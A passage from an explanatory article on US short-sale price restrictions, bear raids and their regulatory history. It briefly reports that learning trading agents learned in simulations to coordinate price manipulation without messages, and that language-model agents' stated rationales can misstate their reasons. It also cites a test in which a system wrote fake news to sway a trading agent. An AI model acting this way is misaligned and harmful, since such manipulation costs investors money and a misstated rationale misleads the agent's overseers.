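# Short-sale price restrictions and AI trading agents that coordinate manipulation

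## Short selling, bear raids and trading agents that learn

A short sale is the sale of a borrowed security, which the seller must later buy back and return. The seller gains if the price falls in between. Regulators in the United States have long worried that short sellers might also cause the fall, and have restricted the prices at which short sales may take place. The uptick rule (Rule 10a-1) lasted from 1938 to 2007. A narrower rule, Rule 201, followed in 2010 and applies only after a share has fallen 10% from the previous close. Both are price tests, which allow or forbid a short sale according to its price relative to the last trade or the best bid.

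The uptick rule dates from a time when people did all the trading. Some trading programs now learn their own strategies from experience, and in simulations from 2025 and 2026, such programs learned to manipulate prices together without exchanging messages. Whether a price test such as the uptick rule would constrain them depends on how they profit from the manipulation, which depends on how the market matches orders.

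### A short sale from start to finish

Suppose a trader thinks a share priced at $50 is worth less. She borrows 1,000 shares through her broker and sells them for $50,000. Ten days later the price is $46. She buys 1,000 shares for $46,000, returns them to the lender and keeps the $4,000 difference, less a fee for the loan. At 3% a year on $50,000, the fee for ten days is about $41.

If the price had risen to $58 instead, she would have lost $8,000 plus the fee. A short seller's potential loss is unlimited because a share price has no ceiling, whereas an ordinary buyer can lose no more than she paid. Brokers therefore demand collateral, and a short seller who cannot supply more when the price rises may have to buy the shares back at the higher price.

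### The order book

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, a list of the orders still waiting for someone to trade with. A bid states a price at which somebody will buy, and an offer states a price at which somebody will sell. Prices move in ticks, a tick being the smallest step by which a quoted price may change. In this invented book the tick is one cent:

| Price | Shares bid for | Shares offered |
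|---|---|---|
| $50.02 | | 500 |
| $50.01 | | 300 |
| $50.00 | 400 | |
| $49.99 | 600 | |
| $49.98 | 1,000 | |

The best bid here is $50.00. US shares trade on many linked markets, and the national best bid is the highest price anyone on those markets is offering to pay. Rule 201 uses this bid as its reference.

A seller can post an offer at $50.01 and wait behind the 300 shares already there until a buyer comes up to that price. She can instead send a marketable order, which is priced to trade at once against an order already waiting. A marketable order to sell 1,000 shares at $49.99 or better takes the 400 at $50.00, then the 600 at $49.99, and leaves $49.98 as the best bid. This two-tick drop in the price is the order's price impact.

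Short sellers can push a price down this way without trading at the lowest price themselves. *Short Sales*, a 1999 request for comment on the uptick rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, describes how. Short sellers use up every bid at one price, and the next sale, at a lower price, then comes from a long seller, someone who owns the shares she is selling. In the order book above, an owner who arrives after the 1,000-share order can get at most $49.98 a share. The record of trades shows an owner selling at the new low, although a short seller used up the higher bids.

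### How a bear raid makes money

In a bear raid, traders sell short to drive a price down, hoping to profit when others sell in response. To see where the profit comes from, assume that every 1,000 shares sold lower the price by one cent and every 1,000 bought raise it by one cent.

1. A raider borrows 100,000 shares of a $50 stock and starts to sell them short.
2. The raider keeps selling through bid after bid until the price reaches $49.00. The average sale brings in $49.50.
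3. Other investors see the fall and sell 150,000 shares of their own. The price drops to $47.50.
4. The raider buys 100,000 shares back, which lifts the price to $48.50. The average purchase costs $48.00.

The raider has made $1.50 a share, or $150,000 before fees. All of it comes from the third step. If nobody else sells, buying back lifts the price from $49.00 to $50.00, the average purchase costs $49.50, and the raider earns nothing. In this simple market, the profit equals the price impact per share, times the raider's position, times the net number of shares that others sell, or $0.00001 × 100,000 × 150,000. If the fall instead attracts bargain hunters who buy 50,000 shares, the raider loses $50,000. Real price impact is less regular than this, but a raider still needs other people to sell.

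Some followers are positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Others have left standing instructions to sell at a set price, or have bought with borrowed money and must sell when their lender asks for more collateral. A raider can also spread bad news, and the possible victims now include software. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, describes a test in which a system called AutoRedTrader wrote fake financial news and refined it using an agent's reactions. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade.

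### Why regulators do not simply ban short selling

Many people blamed bear raids for the crash of 1929, but Congress left open whether to allow short selling and gave the SEC broad power to regulate it. The SEC says short selling has two benefits. One is liquidity, the ease with which people can trade without moving the price. Market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day, often face a buyer when they hold none of the shares the buyer wants. Selling short lets them fill the order at once, so the buyer does not pay a price inflated by a temporary shortage.

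The other benefit is more accurate prices. Someone who thinks a share is overpriced and owns none can act on that opinion only by selling short. Without short sellers, prices would lean towards the views of optimists, who can always buy. Short sales also help keep the prices of related assets in line. An arbitrageur, a trader who profits from price gaps between similar assets, may buy a bond that converts into shares and short the shares if the bond is underpriced relative to them. Such a trader may have no view on whether the company is doing well.

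A short seller who honestly expects a price to fall and one who is conducting a bear raid can send the same order at the same moment, which makes it hard for a rule-maker to separate them. A price test applies regardless of motive. The SEC pointed out that a person could break the uptick rule without any manipulative or fraudulent intent. This seems useful when the seller is a program, since nobody has to establish what the program intended.

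### Programs that follow instructions and programs that learn

Software has traded shares for decades, and most of the rules for it assume that a person wrote the strategy. An execution program might sell 10,000 shares in equal slices over an hour and stop if the price falls 2%. According to Ren and colleagues, supervisors assume that they can inspect such a program's logic, that its only memory is the firm's book of positions, which staff check every day, and that it does the same thing given the same inputs until somebody deliberately changes it. Under these assumptions, the program would conduct a bear raid only if somebody had programmed it to.

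In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earned more reward, which in trading is usually profit. The designer chooses the reward, the available actions and the market data the program receives, but does not specify a strategy. Early on, the program trades more or less at random. If it happens to sell short heavily, other traders follow, and it buys back at a gain, the training makes that sequence a little more likely. After enough repetitions, the program may carry out something very like the four steps above, though no line of its code describes them and it has no concept of manipulation. A program that develops its own strategy from experience is called a learning agent.

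Agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, start instead from a vast body of text. They read news and market data, write out a case for a trade, choose its size and place the order. Some designs copy a trading firm, with analyst, researcher, trader and risk roles that debate before acting. Ren and colleagues find that these agents violate all of the supervisors' assumptions. An agent's written rationale can misstate why it acted. Beliefs stored in its memory carry over between sessions and affect later orders. It may decide differently when given the same inputs, and the company that hosts the model may update it without the trading firm's involvement.

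Developers have started to combine the two technologies by using reinforcement learning to tune language models directly on trading rewards. Such an agent can read a rumour and learn from its own profits how to respond to it.

### How far agents trade on their own in late 2026

Retail investors can already let AI agents trade for them. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the US broker Public began to roll out its agents on 31 March 2026, and Robinhood opened share trading to agents on 27 May and options trading soon after. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched a similar tool on 11 June, and SoFi followed late that month. Robinhood treats a connected agent as a third party's tool and tells customers that Robinhood does not control, supervise or audit the agent.

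That disclaimer drew the attention of seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee, who on 23 June sent the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July. Their letter, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), is mostly about who is responsible when an agent harms its own user. The members also asked whether the SEC had evaluated the risk that agents with similar training data or objectives could contribute to herding or market manipulation. A blogger at elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, could find no public reply by 13 August.

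People in financial firms still closely control most AI agents. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published survey results in October 2026. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents to the full survey used agents to support decisions that humans controlled, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% reported broad autonomy. The respondents come from across financial services, so the figures don't directly measure how many agents trade shares. Professional traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, according to St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026). Their view fits the survey, though they have an interest in the answer.

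The Bank of England's view has moved. In May 2024 Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, which watches over the stability of the UK financial system, discussed the dangers of AI in trading. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) examined how trading firms' use of AI might endanger that stability. According to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2024), a site on financial regulation, Hall feared that a program built to maximise profit without constraints might collude with others, or might learn that amplifying an outside shock is profitable. Hall also thought these dangers explained why firms were then cautious about using neural networks to trade. In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

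Thirteen months later, Hall sounded less relaxed. The Bank of England's *Speeches* page lists a talk by Hall, *Principals and Agents*, for 11 November 2026. The next day, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall had warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. According to Business Quarter, Hall's committee still considered the use of autonomous agents in systemically important financial functions limited in its assessment that same month.

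The Bank is preparing nonetheless by running Project Logos with the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. The project puts AI portfolio managers into simulated markets to study how they behave. The Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said in a June 2026 speech that she doubts people can realistically check everything an agent does, as reported in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Ren and colleagues point out that the model risk guidance US bank supervisors issued in April 2026 excludes agentic AI.

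### What it would mean to constrain such agents

People may mean different things when they ask whether a price test would "constrain" learning agents, and the answer can depend on the meaning. The invented raid above is enough to distinguish these meanings.

Suppose a short-sale price restriction makes the raider take an hour to sell 100,000 shares instead of a minute. Buyers have time to notice the lower price, and owners have time to think before they join in, so fewer may well follow. But if the same 150,000 shares are sold anyway, the raider still earns $150,000, only later in the day.

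A rule that held the raider to 50,000 shares would halve the raider's profit to $75,000, even if the followers sold just as much as before. The share price would still fall to $48.00, compared with $47.50 in the unrestricted raid, so investors who sold near the bottom would get only about 50 cents more per share.

A short-sale restriction can make tacit coordination less profitable without removing the reason to coordinate. Agents coordinate tacitly when they act together without messages or an agreement, by responding to prices or to each other's actions. For example, suppose two agents can each short 50,000 shares, and followers sell only once the price has dropped a full dollar. An agent that raids alone pushes the price down 50 cents, attracts no followers and breaks even before costs. If both raid at once, they earn $75,000 each. If a rule then adds $30,000 to each agent's costs, a joint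 raid still earns them $45,000 each, so each agent still does best to join in when the other does.

It may still keep the agents from finding the joint raid. Learning agents discover it by trial, and each solo attempt now loses $30,000, which teaches them to stop trying. A rule could also have the opposite effect, because every trader knows at what price a 10% fall occurs, and that threshold might give agents that never communicate a common cue to act on.

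## How the uptick rule and its successor work

The uptick rule compared the price of a short sale with the last trades in the share, while Rule 201 compares it with the best bid, so one rule can allow an order that the other would block. From 1994 to 2007, many Nasdaq shares had a separate test based on whether the best bid had just risen or fallen.

### The uptick rule

The New York Stock Exchange had barred short sales below the last sale price since October 1931. The SEC's first version of the uptick rule, which took effect on 8 February 1938 after a steep fall in share prices, required short sales to be above the last sale price. Most shares then traded in eighths of a dollar, so after a sale at $50 a short seller could ask no less than $50.125.

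Jones (2010), in *Shorting Restrictions*, explains why this soon proved unworkable. If two short sellers were both offering shares at $50.125 and one found a buyer, $50.125 became the last sale price and the other had to raise her price to $50.25. Even without a competing seller, a short seller who had 500 shares to sell and found a buyer for only 100 had to ask an eighth of a dollar more for the next batch.

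The SEC relaxed the rule in March 1939, and the amended version lasted, with minor changes, until 2007. Under the test restated in the SEC's repeal notice, *Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2007), a trader could sell short at a price above the last sale price (a plus tick), or at the last sale price if that was higher than the last different price (a zero-plus tick). The rule barred other short sales, with narrow exceptions.

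Suppose a share trades at $49.99 and then twice at $50.00. The last different price was lower, so a short sale at $50.00 is on a zero-plus tick and is legal. If the trades had been at $50.01, $50.00 and $50.00, the same short sale would have been illegal. More trades at $50.00 would not change either result, because only the direction of the last price change matters.

The last sale usually meant the last one on the consolidated tape, the combined record of trades from different markets. An exchange could use its own trades instead, and the SEC noted in 1999 that the New York and American exchanges did so. A short sale could therefore be legal on one exchange and illegal on another at the same moment.

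Sellers also had to net their positions in a stock to tell whether a sale was short. A firm that owned 1,000 shares in one account and was short 1,000 in another had a net position of zero, so its next sale was a short sale.

The SEC made the first exception two days after the rule took effect, when it let traders sell short at lower prices on regional exchanges if this brought prices there into line with the main market. In April 1938 it exempted holders of warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, when they shorted the shares as a hedge. Many later exceptions also covered arbitrage and hedging. The SEC reasoned that traders have no incentive to push the price down if a loss on another holding would cancel their gain on the short sale.

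The rule's effect also depended on the size of the tick. In June 1999, when most shares traded in sixteenths of a dollar, one tick was 0.136% of the average price per share traded on the New York exchange, which was about $45.88. A one-cent tick would have been about 0.02%. Smaller ticks made the rule easier to satisfy, since a short seller needed to get only a cent more than the last sale price, but they also allowed a one-cent dip to stop her from selling at the last price.

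### Nasdaq's bid test

The uptick rule covered exchange-listed shares, and Nasdaq did not become an exchange until 2006. In 1994 the SEC approved a separate test for Nasdaq shares from the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' self-regulatory body. Short sellers could sell at the current best bid if it was higher than the previous best bid, but had to get a price above the current bid if it was lower.

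For example, if the best bid falls from $20.00 to $19.95, a short sale at $19.95 breaks the rule. If the bid then rises to $19.97, a short seller may sell at $19.97. The price of the last trade doesn't matter. The NASD exempted qualified market makers, including those in options and warrants.

By 2005 the uptick rule applied to about 4,000 securities and the bid test to about 2,800, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Regulation SHO*, the 2010 release that adopted Rule 201. No price test applied to Nasdaq shares traded on other exchanges or to many thinly traded shares. The SEC eliminated both tests in 2007, partly because their coverage was uneven.

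### Rule 201

Rule 201 takes effect only after a share trades at least 10% below its previous close. If a share closed at $50.00, it must trade at $45.00 or less to trigger the rule. A bid of $44.00 does not count unless someone accepts it, and the trade must take place during regular hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. A newly listed share has no previous close, so the rule cannot apply on its first day.

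A fall in price can trigger the restriction even if short sellers played no part in it. If a company publishes bad results overnight and its shares open 12% lower, the first trade triggers the restriction. For this reason, several trading firms wanted the SEC to measure the fall from the opening price. The SEC chose the previous close because exchanges know it well in advance and have time to correct errors, and because a thinly traded share may not have an opening price when the market opens.

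Once the restriction is triggered, all short sales must take place above the current national best bid, unless an exception applies. The restriction lasts for the rest of that day and all of the next trading day, so one triggered on Friday lasts through Monday. Some firms asked the SEC to lift the restriction as soon as the price recovered, but it declined, arguing that a shorter restriction might not have time to work.

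If the share falls another 10% on the second day, measured from the first day's close, the restriction runs for one more day. This can happen any number of times, according to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 201 of Regulation SHO* (2017). But because each day's fall is measured from the previous day's close, a share that loses 9% a day for three days can end up about 25% lower without triggering the rule.

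Rule 201 does not specify how far above the bid a short sale must be priced. If the best bid is $50.00 and the best offer is $50.01, a system that matches buyers and sellers at the midpoint can execute a short sale at $50.005. Several commenters wanted a gap of more than a cent. The SEC's staff had found that a gap of five or ten cents might amount to a ban on short selling in some stocks, especially when prices were not moving quickly.

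The SEC used the bid instead of the last sale for practical reasons. Firms had up to 90 seconds to report a trade, and reports from different markets could arrive out of order and create false upticks. Bids, by contrast, are firm commitments. With a test based on the current bid, trading systems also don't have to track whether the previous price was higher or lower.

### One falling share under both tests

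The table follows a share that closed at $50.00 yesterday and has dropped to about $45 today. Its last trade before the table begins was at $45.10. All the trades shown are sales by owners. After each change, a short seller tries to sell at the price in the fourth column, and the last two columns show whether each rule allows it. We assume that none of her attempts leads to a trade, so that the sequence is the same under both rules.

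| Step | Last trade | Best bid | Short sale tried at | Uptick rule | Rule 201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45.12 | $45.12 | $45.12 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 | $45.08 | $45.07 | $45.07 | Refused | Allowed |
| 3 | $45.00 | $44.99 | $44.99 | Refused | Refused |
| 4 | $45.00 | $44.95 | $44.96 | Refused | Allowed |
| 5 | $44.95 | $44.90 | $44.91 | Refused | Allowed |
| 6 | $44.97 | $44.97 | $44.97 | Allowed | Refused |
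| 7 | $44.97 | $44.96 | $44.97 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 8 | $46.50 | $46.50 | $46.50 | Allowed | Refused |

Rule 201 does not yet restrict short sales in steps 1 and 2, so the short seller can sell at any bid. The trade at $45.00 in step 3 triggers the restriction. In step 4 nobody trades, but the best bid drops to $44.95, which makes a short sale at $44.96 legal under Rule 201. The uptick rule would still prohibit that sale because its price is below the last sale price.

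The price rise in step 6 reverses the two rules' results. The uptick rule allows a short sale at $44.97 because it is a zero-plus tick, but Rule 201 forbids it because it is at the bid. Rule 201 still applies in step 8, although the share is by then only 7% below yesterday's close. Nasdaq's bid test would have blocked the short sales in steps 2 and 3 and allowed all the later ones.

### What the tests limit

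Neither the uptick rule nor Rule 201 limits how many shares a trader can sell short in a given period. If a buyer wants 100,000 shares at a permitted price, one short seller can supply them all at once.

The uptick rule instead limited who could take the price to a new low. In the earlier order book, with bids for 400 shares at $50.00 and 600 at $49.99, a short seller can sell 400 shares at $50.00 if the last price change was a rise to that price. She cannot then sell at $49.99, because that is below the last sale price, but someone who owns shares can. The effect, as the SEC put it in 1992, was to require "that each successive lower price be established by a long seller".

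Short sellers could still sell at lower and lower prices during a long decline without setting a new low themselves. Suppose owners sell down to $49.97 and a buyer then bids $49.98. A short seller may sell at $49.98 because that is above the last sale price. Another owner can then sell at $49.96, a buyer can bid $49.97, and the short seller can sell again.

The uptick rule only partly met its aim of stopping short sellers from using up all the bids at one price. When the last price change was down, short sellers could not sell to bidders at or below the last sale price. But when it was up, they could use up every bid at the last sale price, as the short seller did with those 400 shares.

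Rule 201 closes this gap while it is in force. Short sellers normally cannot sell to existing bids at any price and have to wait for a buyer who will pay more than the best bid. Many of them would have to trade differently. One commenter told the SEC that in July and August 2007 an average of 37% of short-sale orders in a broad group of New York-listed shares were marketable. The commenter acknowledged that short sellers would adapt their orders to a new rule, so the 37% figure does not measure how much short selling the rule would prevent.

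Rule 201 is looser than the uptick rule in another respect, because its permitted price follows the bid down. If a buyer had accepted the short seller's $44.96 offer in step 4, the short seller would have set a new low for the day, which the uptick rule would have prevented. The bid had to fall before she could offer that price, but a bid can fall without any owner selling, because buyers can cancel their orders.

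Short sellers don't have to watch the bid themselves, because the trading venue may adjust the price of their orders. In an example from the SEC, a short seller sends an order at $47.00 when the best bid is also $47.00. The venue may raise the order's price to $47.01 and display it. If the bid falls, the venue may lower the order to the seller's original $47.00, but no further. If the seller had set a limit of $46.00, the venue could have kept lowering the order to that price as the bid fell.

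Some commenters worried that such offers would depress prices, because buyers might read them as bad news and withdraw their bids. The SEC argued that waiting offers add depth to the market. Both can be true, because a buyer who wants 10,000 shares benefits from finding them on offer a cent above the bid, but those shares also hold the price down until somebody buys them.

### Who checks the order

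Under the uptick rule, the SEC prohibited the illegal short sale itself. Rule 201 instead puts the duty on trading venues, meaning exchanges, alternative trading systems and firms that execute orders internally. They must have written procedures reasonably designed to prevent illegal short sales, monitor whether these work and promptly fix any defects. An order goes through several hands:

1. The exchange that lists the share decides whether the price has fallen 10%. It notifies the central processor that combines market data, which tells everybody else. Another venue's own data showing a 10% fall is not enough.
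2. The broker marks each sell order "long", "short" or "short exempt".
3. The venue compares an order marked "short" with the national best bid. It can execute or display the order if the price is legal. If not, it can reject the order or raise the price to a legal one.

The venue tests a displayed order when the order first appears. If the bid later rises to meet the order, the sale can still go through, because other rules require venues to honour the prices they display. A hidden order must pass the test when it executes.

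A trading venue skips its price check on orders marked "short exempt." A broker may use this mark after checking that the order's price is above the national best bid when it sends the order. If the bid rises while the order is on its way to the venue, the order may trade at or below the new bid. The SEC's staff do not let brokers use the mark this way for fully hidden orders, which would otherwise avoid the price check at execution.

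A broker may also mark an order "short exempt" if the order falls under a listed exception and the broker can show reasonable grounds for relying on that exception. Other firms can pass the order along without rechecking the mark, as Nasdaq does when it sends such orders to other venues. The system therefore depends heavily on the first broker to mark orders correctly.

### The exceptions, and why market makers have none of their own

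Most of the listed exceptions come from the old uptick rule. They cover sellers who own the shares but cannot deliver them yet, some odd-lot trades (fewer than the standard 100 shares), and underwriters who sell more shares than an offering contains. A broker can also use an exception when it sells shares to a customer and buys matching shares elsewhere, or when it sells for a customer who owns the shares.

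Only some forms of arbitrage are exempt. The domestic arbitrage exception can cover the convertible-bond trade described earlier, if the trader shorts no more shares than the bond converts into. Another exception covers price gaps between US and foreign markets. But the staff refuse to apply the domestic exception to the much more routine arbitrage between an exchange-traded fund and the shares it holds.

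Some sales at a volume-weighted average price, an average over a period with larger trades weighted more heavily, are also exempt. The period must be long enough that the broker could not reasonably have known the price when it agreed to the trade. The price test does not apply while the market is crossed, meaning the best bid is higher than the best offer.

Market makers received no general exemption, although Nasdaq's bid test had given them one. The SEC said in 2010 that it did not think one was necessary, and its staff repeated this in 2017. One likely reason is that market makers ordinarily offer shares above the bid, which remains legal. An exemption would also have let some of the market's busiest short sellers keep selling at the bid during a steep fall.

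Rule 201 mainly burdens market makers who need to hedge quickly. A dealer who has just sold put options, which gain value when the share price falls, may want to short the shares at once to offset the risk. Under the rule, the dealer has to wait for a buyer, perhaps while the price keeps dropping.

### How often Rule 201 was expected to apply

Before adopting the rule, the SEC's staff applied the 10% trigger to past prices. On an average day from April 2001 to September 2009, about 4% of the covered securities would have hit the trigger. In the calm years from 2004 to 2006, the figure was about 1.3%.

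More shares than that would have been restricted, because each restriction lasts into a second day. In a more detailed estimate from the same SEC release, 3.4% of shares trigger the rule on an average day and another 2.6% are still restricted from the day before, for a total of 6.0%. Short sellers in the other 94% or so would have faced no price test.

The daily figures vary widely around the average. An estimated 68.1% of shares would have traded under the restriction for at least part of 10 October 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis, compared with 0.6% on 24 November 2006. Low-priced shares were also much more likely to be affected. According to an industry estimate for November 2008 to March 2009, which measured falls from the opening price, the trigger would have affected about 3% of shares priced above $10 and 16.5% of those below.

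### Price tests in other markets

In 2013, Japan replaced its permanent price test with one that, like Rule 201, applies only after a 10% fall. The new test compares the price of a short sale with the last trade, as the uptick rule did. South Korea also uses the last trade, but its test doesn't require a large fall first. South Korea let short selling resume in March 2025 after a ban of almost 17 months.

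Hong Kong reinstated its price test in 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, with the best offer as the reference price. If the best bid is $20.00 and the best offer is $20.10, a short seller there must ask at least $20.10, whereas Rule 201 would let her ask $20.01. The European Union's 2012 regulation on short selling set no standing price test but let national regulators decide whether to restrict short selling in a liquid share that falls 10% in a day.

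## The record of bear raids, and why the rule came, went and returned

Regulators wrote these price tests largely to stop bear raids, although they usually had better evidence of falling prices than of raids. To prove a raid, an investigator must show that particular traders sold short to lower a price, that other people sold in response, and that the traders then bought back at a profit. To prove a coordinated raid, the investigator must also show that the traders acted together. Records of short selling have rarely been detailed enough for this.

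### The crash of 1929 and the exchange's restrictions

In the early 20th century, raiders were often professional traders who pooled their money. Accounts from the time stress the manipulation, but Jones points out that these traders often had bad news about the company that wasn't public. Their selling could therefore bring the price closer to what the shares were worth.

Some people almost immediately blamed such raids for the crash of October 1929. The New York Stock Exchange responded by asking its members for their short interest, the number of shares sold short and not yet bought back. On 12 November it came to 0.15% of all shares outstanding, compared with 4.74% in June 2008. By then, short sellers had little money bet on a further fall. But a successful raider would already have bought back, so the count is weak evidence about what happened in October.

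Prices kept falling through 1930 and into 1931. Members of Congress introduced bills to ban short selling, and President Hoover became involved. The exchange defended the practice in public while its officials privately urged members to do less of it. When Britain abandoned the gold standard on Sunday 20 September 1931, the exchange feared a wave of selling and banned all short sales for two days. Large stocks fell by less than 1% each day.

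The ban also stopped dealers from selling short to supply buyers. The exchange's president, Richard Whitney, later reported that within two hours officials saw a danger of "crazy and dangerous price advances". At one point, orders to buy about 8,000 General Motors shares had piled up, and nobody was offering any near the last price. Short selling resumed on the Wednesday.

On 6 October the exchange tried something milder. It told members to mark every sell order long or short, and it treated short sales below the last price as "demoralizing" trades, which it had always prohibited. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, rose 14.9% that day, its biggest daily move in either direction in 1931 or 1932. If raiders had been holding prices down, the most heavily shorted stocks should have rebounded the most, but Jones found no such pattern among the 30 companies.

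From 1 April 1932, brokers also needed customers' written consent before lending their shares, and many customers had not signed in time. On 31 March, borrowing a US Steel share for one day cost half a percent of its price, equivalent to more than 180% a year. Short interest fell by 29% in two weeks, and by then the cost of borrowing had returned to normal.

Meanwhile the Senate Banking Committee was looking for the raiders. On 8 April it subpoenaed Whitney to supply the name and position of everyone with an open short account, and on 21 April it published a list of about 150 entries, covering those who were short at least 2,500 shares. The largest position was 49,000 shares, less than 2% of the exchange's total short interest. The *Wall Street Journal* remarked that many reputed bears were missing. Some entries were trading firms with uninformative names, and reporters who looked into who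 owned them found nothing sensational.

The list covered positions on only one date, and total short interest dropped 6% on that date, so some traders may have sold less or bought back early to stay off it. The list showed that short sellers had concentrated on a small group of stocks, which had also fallen the most. The figures fitted both of the arguments that a *New York Times* columnist predicted. Opponents of short selling would use them against the practice, and its defenders would reply that short sellers had picked the weakest companies.

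### The SEC's study of 1937

The Dow lost almost 35% between the end of July and the end of December 1937, and rumours spread that bear raids had returned. The SEC examined trading in two weeks of the decline, 7 to 13 September and 18 to 23 October. It found that short sales were a small part of total sales, but that a few exchange members had at times sold certain stocks short heavily while their prices were falling.

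One episode, outside the two weeks, involved US Steel on 5 October. Prices were steadying late in the day after a sharp drop when orders to short 2,700 shares came from the exchange floor. By Jones's account, that was about a fifth of the stock's average daily volume. The SEC worried that public buyers "could not withstand this concerted assault".

This is probably as close as the early record comes to a coordinated raid. The selling was large and came when pushing prices down could do a lot of damage. But heavy short selling and a falling price do not prove that the sellers had an agreement, that shareholders followed them in selling, or that they bought back at a gain. Traders on the same floor, watching the same price, might each have decided independently to sell.

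Frederick Macaulay and David Durand later studied the 1937 slump, including individual traders' dealings in US Steel. In their 1951 book, they found no conclusive statistical evidence that short selling had materially affected the size of major rises or falls in the market as a whole, according to *The Uptick Rule*, a 2010 Congressional Research Service report. The New York exchange had asked for the study and had an interest in the answer. The finding also concerns the whole market, so it does not rule out raids on single stocks.

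The SEC announced the uptick rule on 24 January 1938, surprising exchange officials, who were used to discussing new rules with the agency first. Erik Sirri ran the SEC division responsible for trading rules when the agency reconsidered price tests in 2009. His paper *Regulatory Politics and Short Selling* cites a history of the SEC that describes the rule as part of a contest between the agency and the exchange over the exchange's reform. Until then the SEC had let the exchange draft its own rules, and this was the first the agency imposed. The 1937 findings were probably not the SEC's only reason to act.

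### Seventy years of doubt

In 1963 the SEC's Special Study of Securities Markets, which Congress had requested, found that short sales made up a larger share of trading when prices fell. It concluded that the short-sale rules had not prevented the harm they were supposed to prevent, and recommended collecting better data on short sales.

Thirteen years later, the SEC still considered the data inadequate. It thought conclusive evidence might be impossible to gather while the rule limited the trades it wanted to study, so it proposed suspending the rule for some or all stocks. Eight of the 12 commenters strongly opposed this. The New York exchange predicted bigger daily price swings and faster declines. The SEC dropped the proposal in 1980.

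A House committee supported the rule in 1991, calling it a stabilising force that should extend to Nasdaq. But the committee also thought that investors greatly overestimated short sellers' power to manipulate prices. It was more concerned about an apparent pattern of destructive rumours aimed at companies that some investors had shorted, which a price test does nothing to stop.

The SEC finally ran its experiment from 2005 to 2007, lifting the price tests for about a third of the largest stocks, and the results generally supported repeal. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, added that trading was more transparent than in 1938, that regulators had better means of surveillance, and that one-cent ticks had weakened the test. The agency also wanted to stop traders from choosing a market because its price test was looser.

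The SEC received only 27 comment letters on the proposal, most of them in favour. Two individual investors wanted to keep a price test as a defence against bear raids. One supporter of repeal suggested a restriction that would apply only after a 10% fall, to prevent panic in a collapse. The New York exchange gave qualified support but warned that no unusually rapid and large decline had occurred during the trial, so nobody could measure how unrestricted short selling would affect such a decline. It asked for the power to impose a price test in those conditions, and the SEC refused.

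The exchange had a good point. A bear raider needs other investors to sell too, and far more of them are ready to panic, or have lenders who will force them to sell, in a crash than in a calm market. A trial during calm years could show the rule's day-to-day drawbacks but not much about how useful it would be in a crisis. The repeal took effect on 3 July 2007 and received little attention in the financial press.

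### The Citigroup claim

Within four months of the repeal, Citigroup, one of the largest US banks, suffered what looked like the raid that opponents had feared. Misra, Lagi and Bar-Yam (2011), in *Evidence of market manipulation in the financial crisis*, studied daily records of how many of the bank's shares were on loan. On 1 November 2007 that number rose by about 130 million. Trading volume jumped from 73 million shares the day before to 171 million, and the price fell 6.9%. On 7 November borrowers returned 202 million shares. By that day's close the price had fallen another $4.82, and Misra and colleagues estimated that the short sellers gained $640 million.

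The researchers calculated that two such extreme days would fall so close together by chance about once in 4 billion years. They treated the two days as independent, but anyone who borrows 130 million shares must eventually return them, whatever the reason for borrowing them, so the first day made the second much more likely. They had also searched the records of several prominent companies for unusual days, which improved their chances of finding one.

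Only 121 million Citigroup shares traded on 7 November, the second day, so the borrowers cannot have bought all 202 million through recorded trades that day. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that some may have traded privately, or that the borrowers may never have sold them.

There was also plenty of bad news about Citigroup. A bank analyst's downgrade was widely reported on 1 November. The chief executive, Charles Prince, resigned on 4 November, and that weekend the bank announced a further $8 billion to $11 billion of write-downs. Peel (2007) reported in *It's A Bottom Pickin' Market* that the shares lost about another 7% when the market opened on Monday. Misra and colleagues argue that news cannot explain the borrowing because owners and short sellers should react to it in the same way. That seems doubtful, because studies reviewed by Jones find short sellers unusually well informed. A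 large investor who correctly expected the write-downs could have produced the same lending records.

Ekkehart Boehmer, a financial economist and former director of research at the New York exchange, raised another objection in Science News' *Smells like a bear raid*. If the traders had pushed the price down artificially, it should have recovered once they bought the shares back. But the price kept falling, and they could have made ten times as much by waiting two more months. "We can't rule out manipulation, but we don't have evidence of it either," Boehmer said.

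After the paper came out, the exchange gave the researchers information that let them interpret its short-sale records, which showed that short sales had made up about a quarter of its Citigroup volume on 1 November, a normal share. In an addendum, Misra and colleagues suggest that traders may have disguised short sales by moving borrowed shares between their own accounts, so that one account seemed to own what it sold. They concede that the uptick rule might not have prevented such sales, although the paper's abstract states that the rule would have prevented the raid. Rule 201 would not have applied, because the price never fell more than 9% below the previous close.

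The lending records do not include the borrowers' names, so the 130 million shares could have gone to a single fund, a group working together or several investors who had read the same analyst's research.

### Bear Stearns, Lehman and the staff studies

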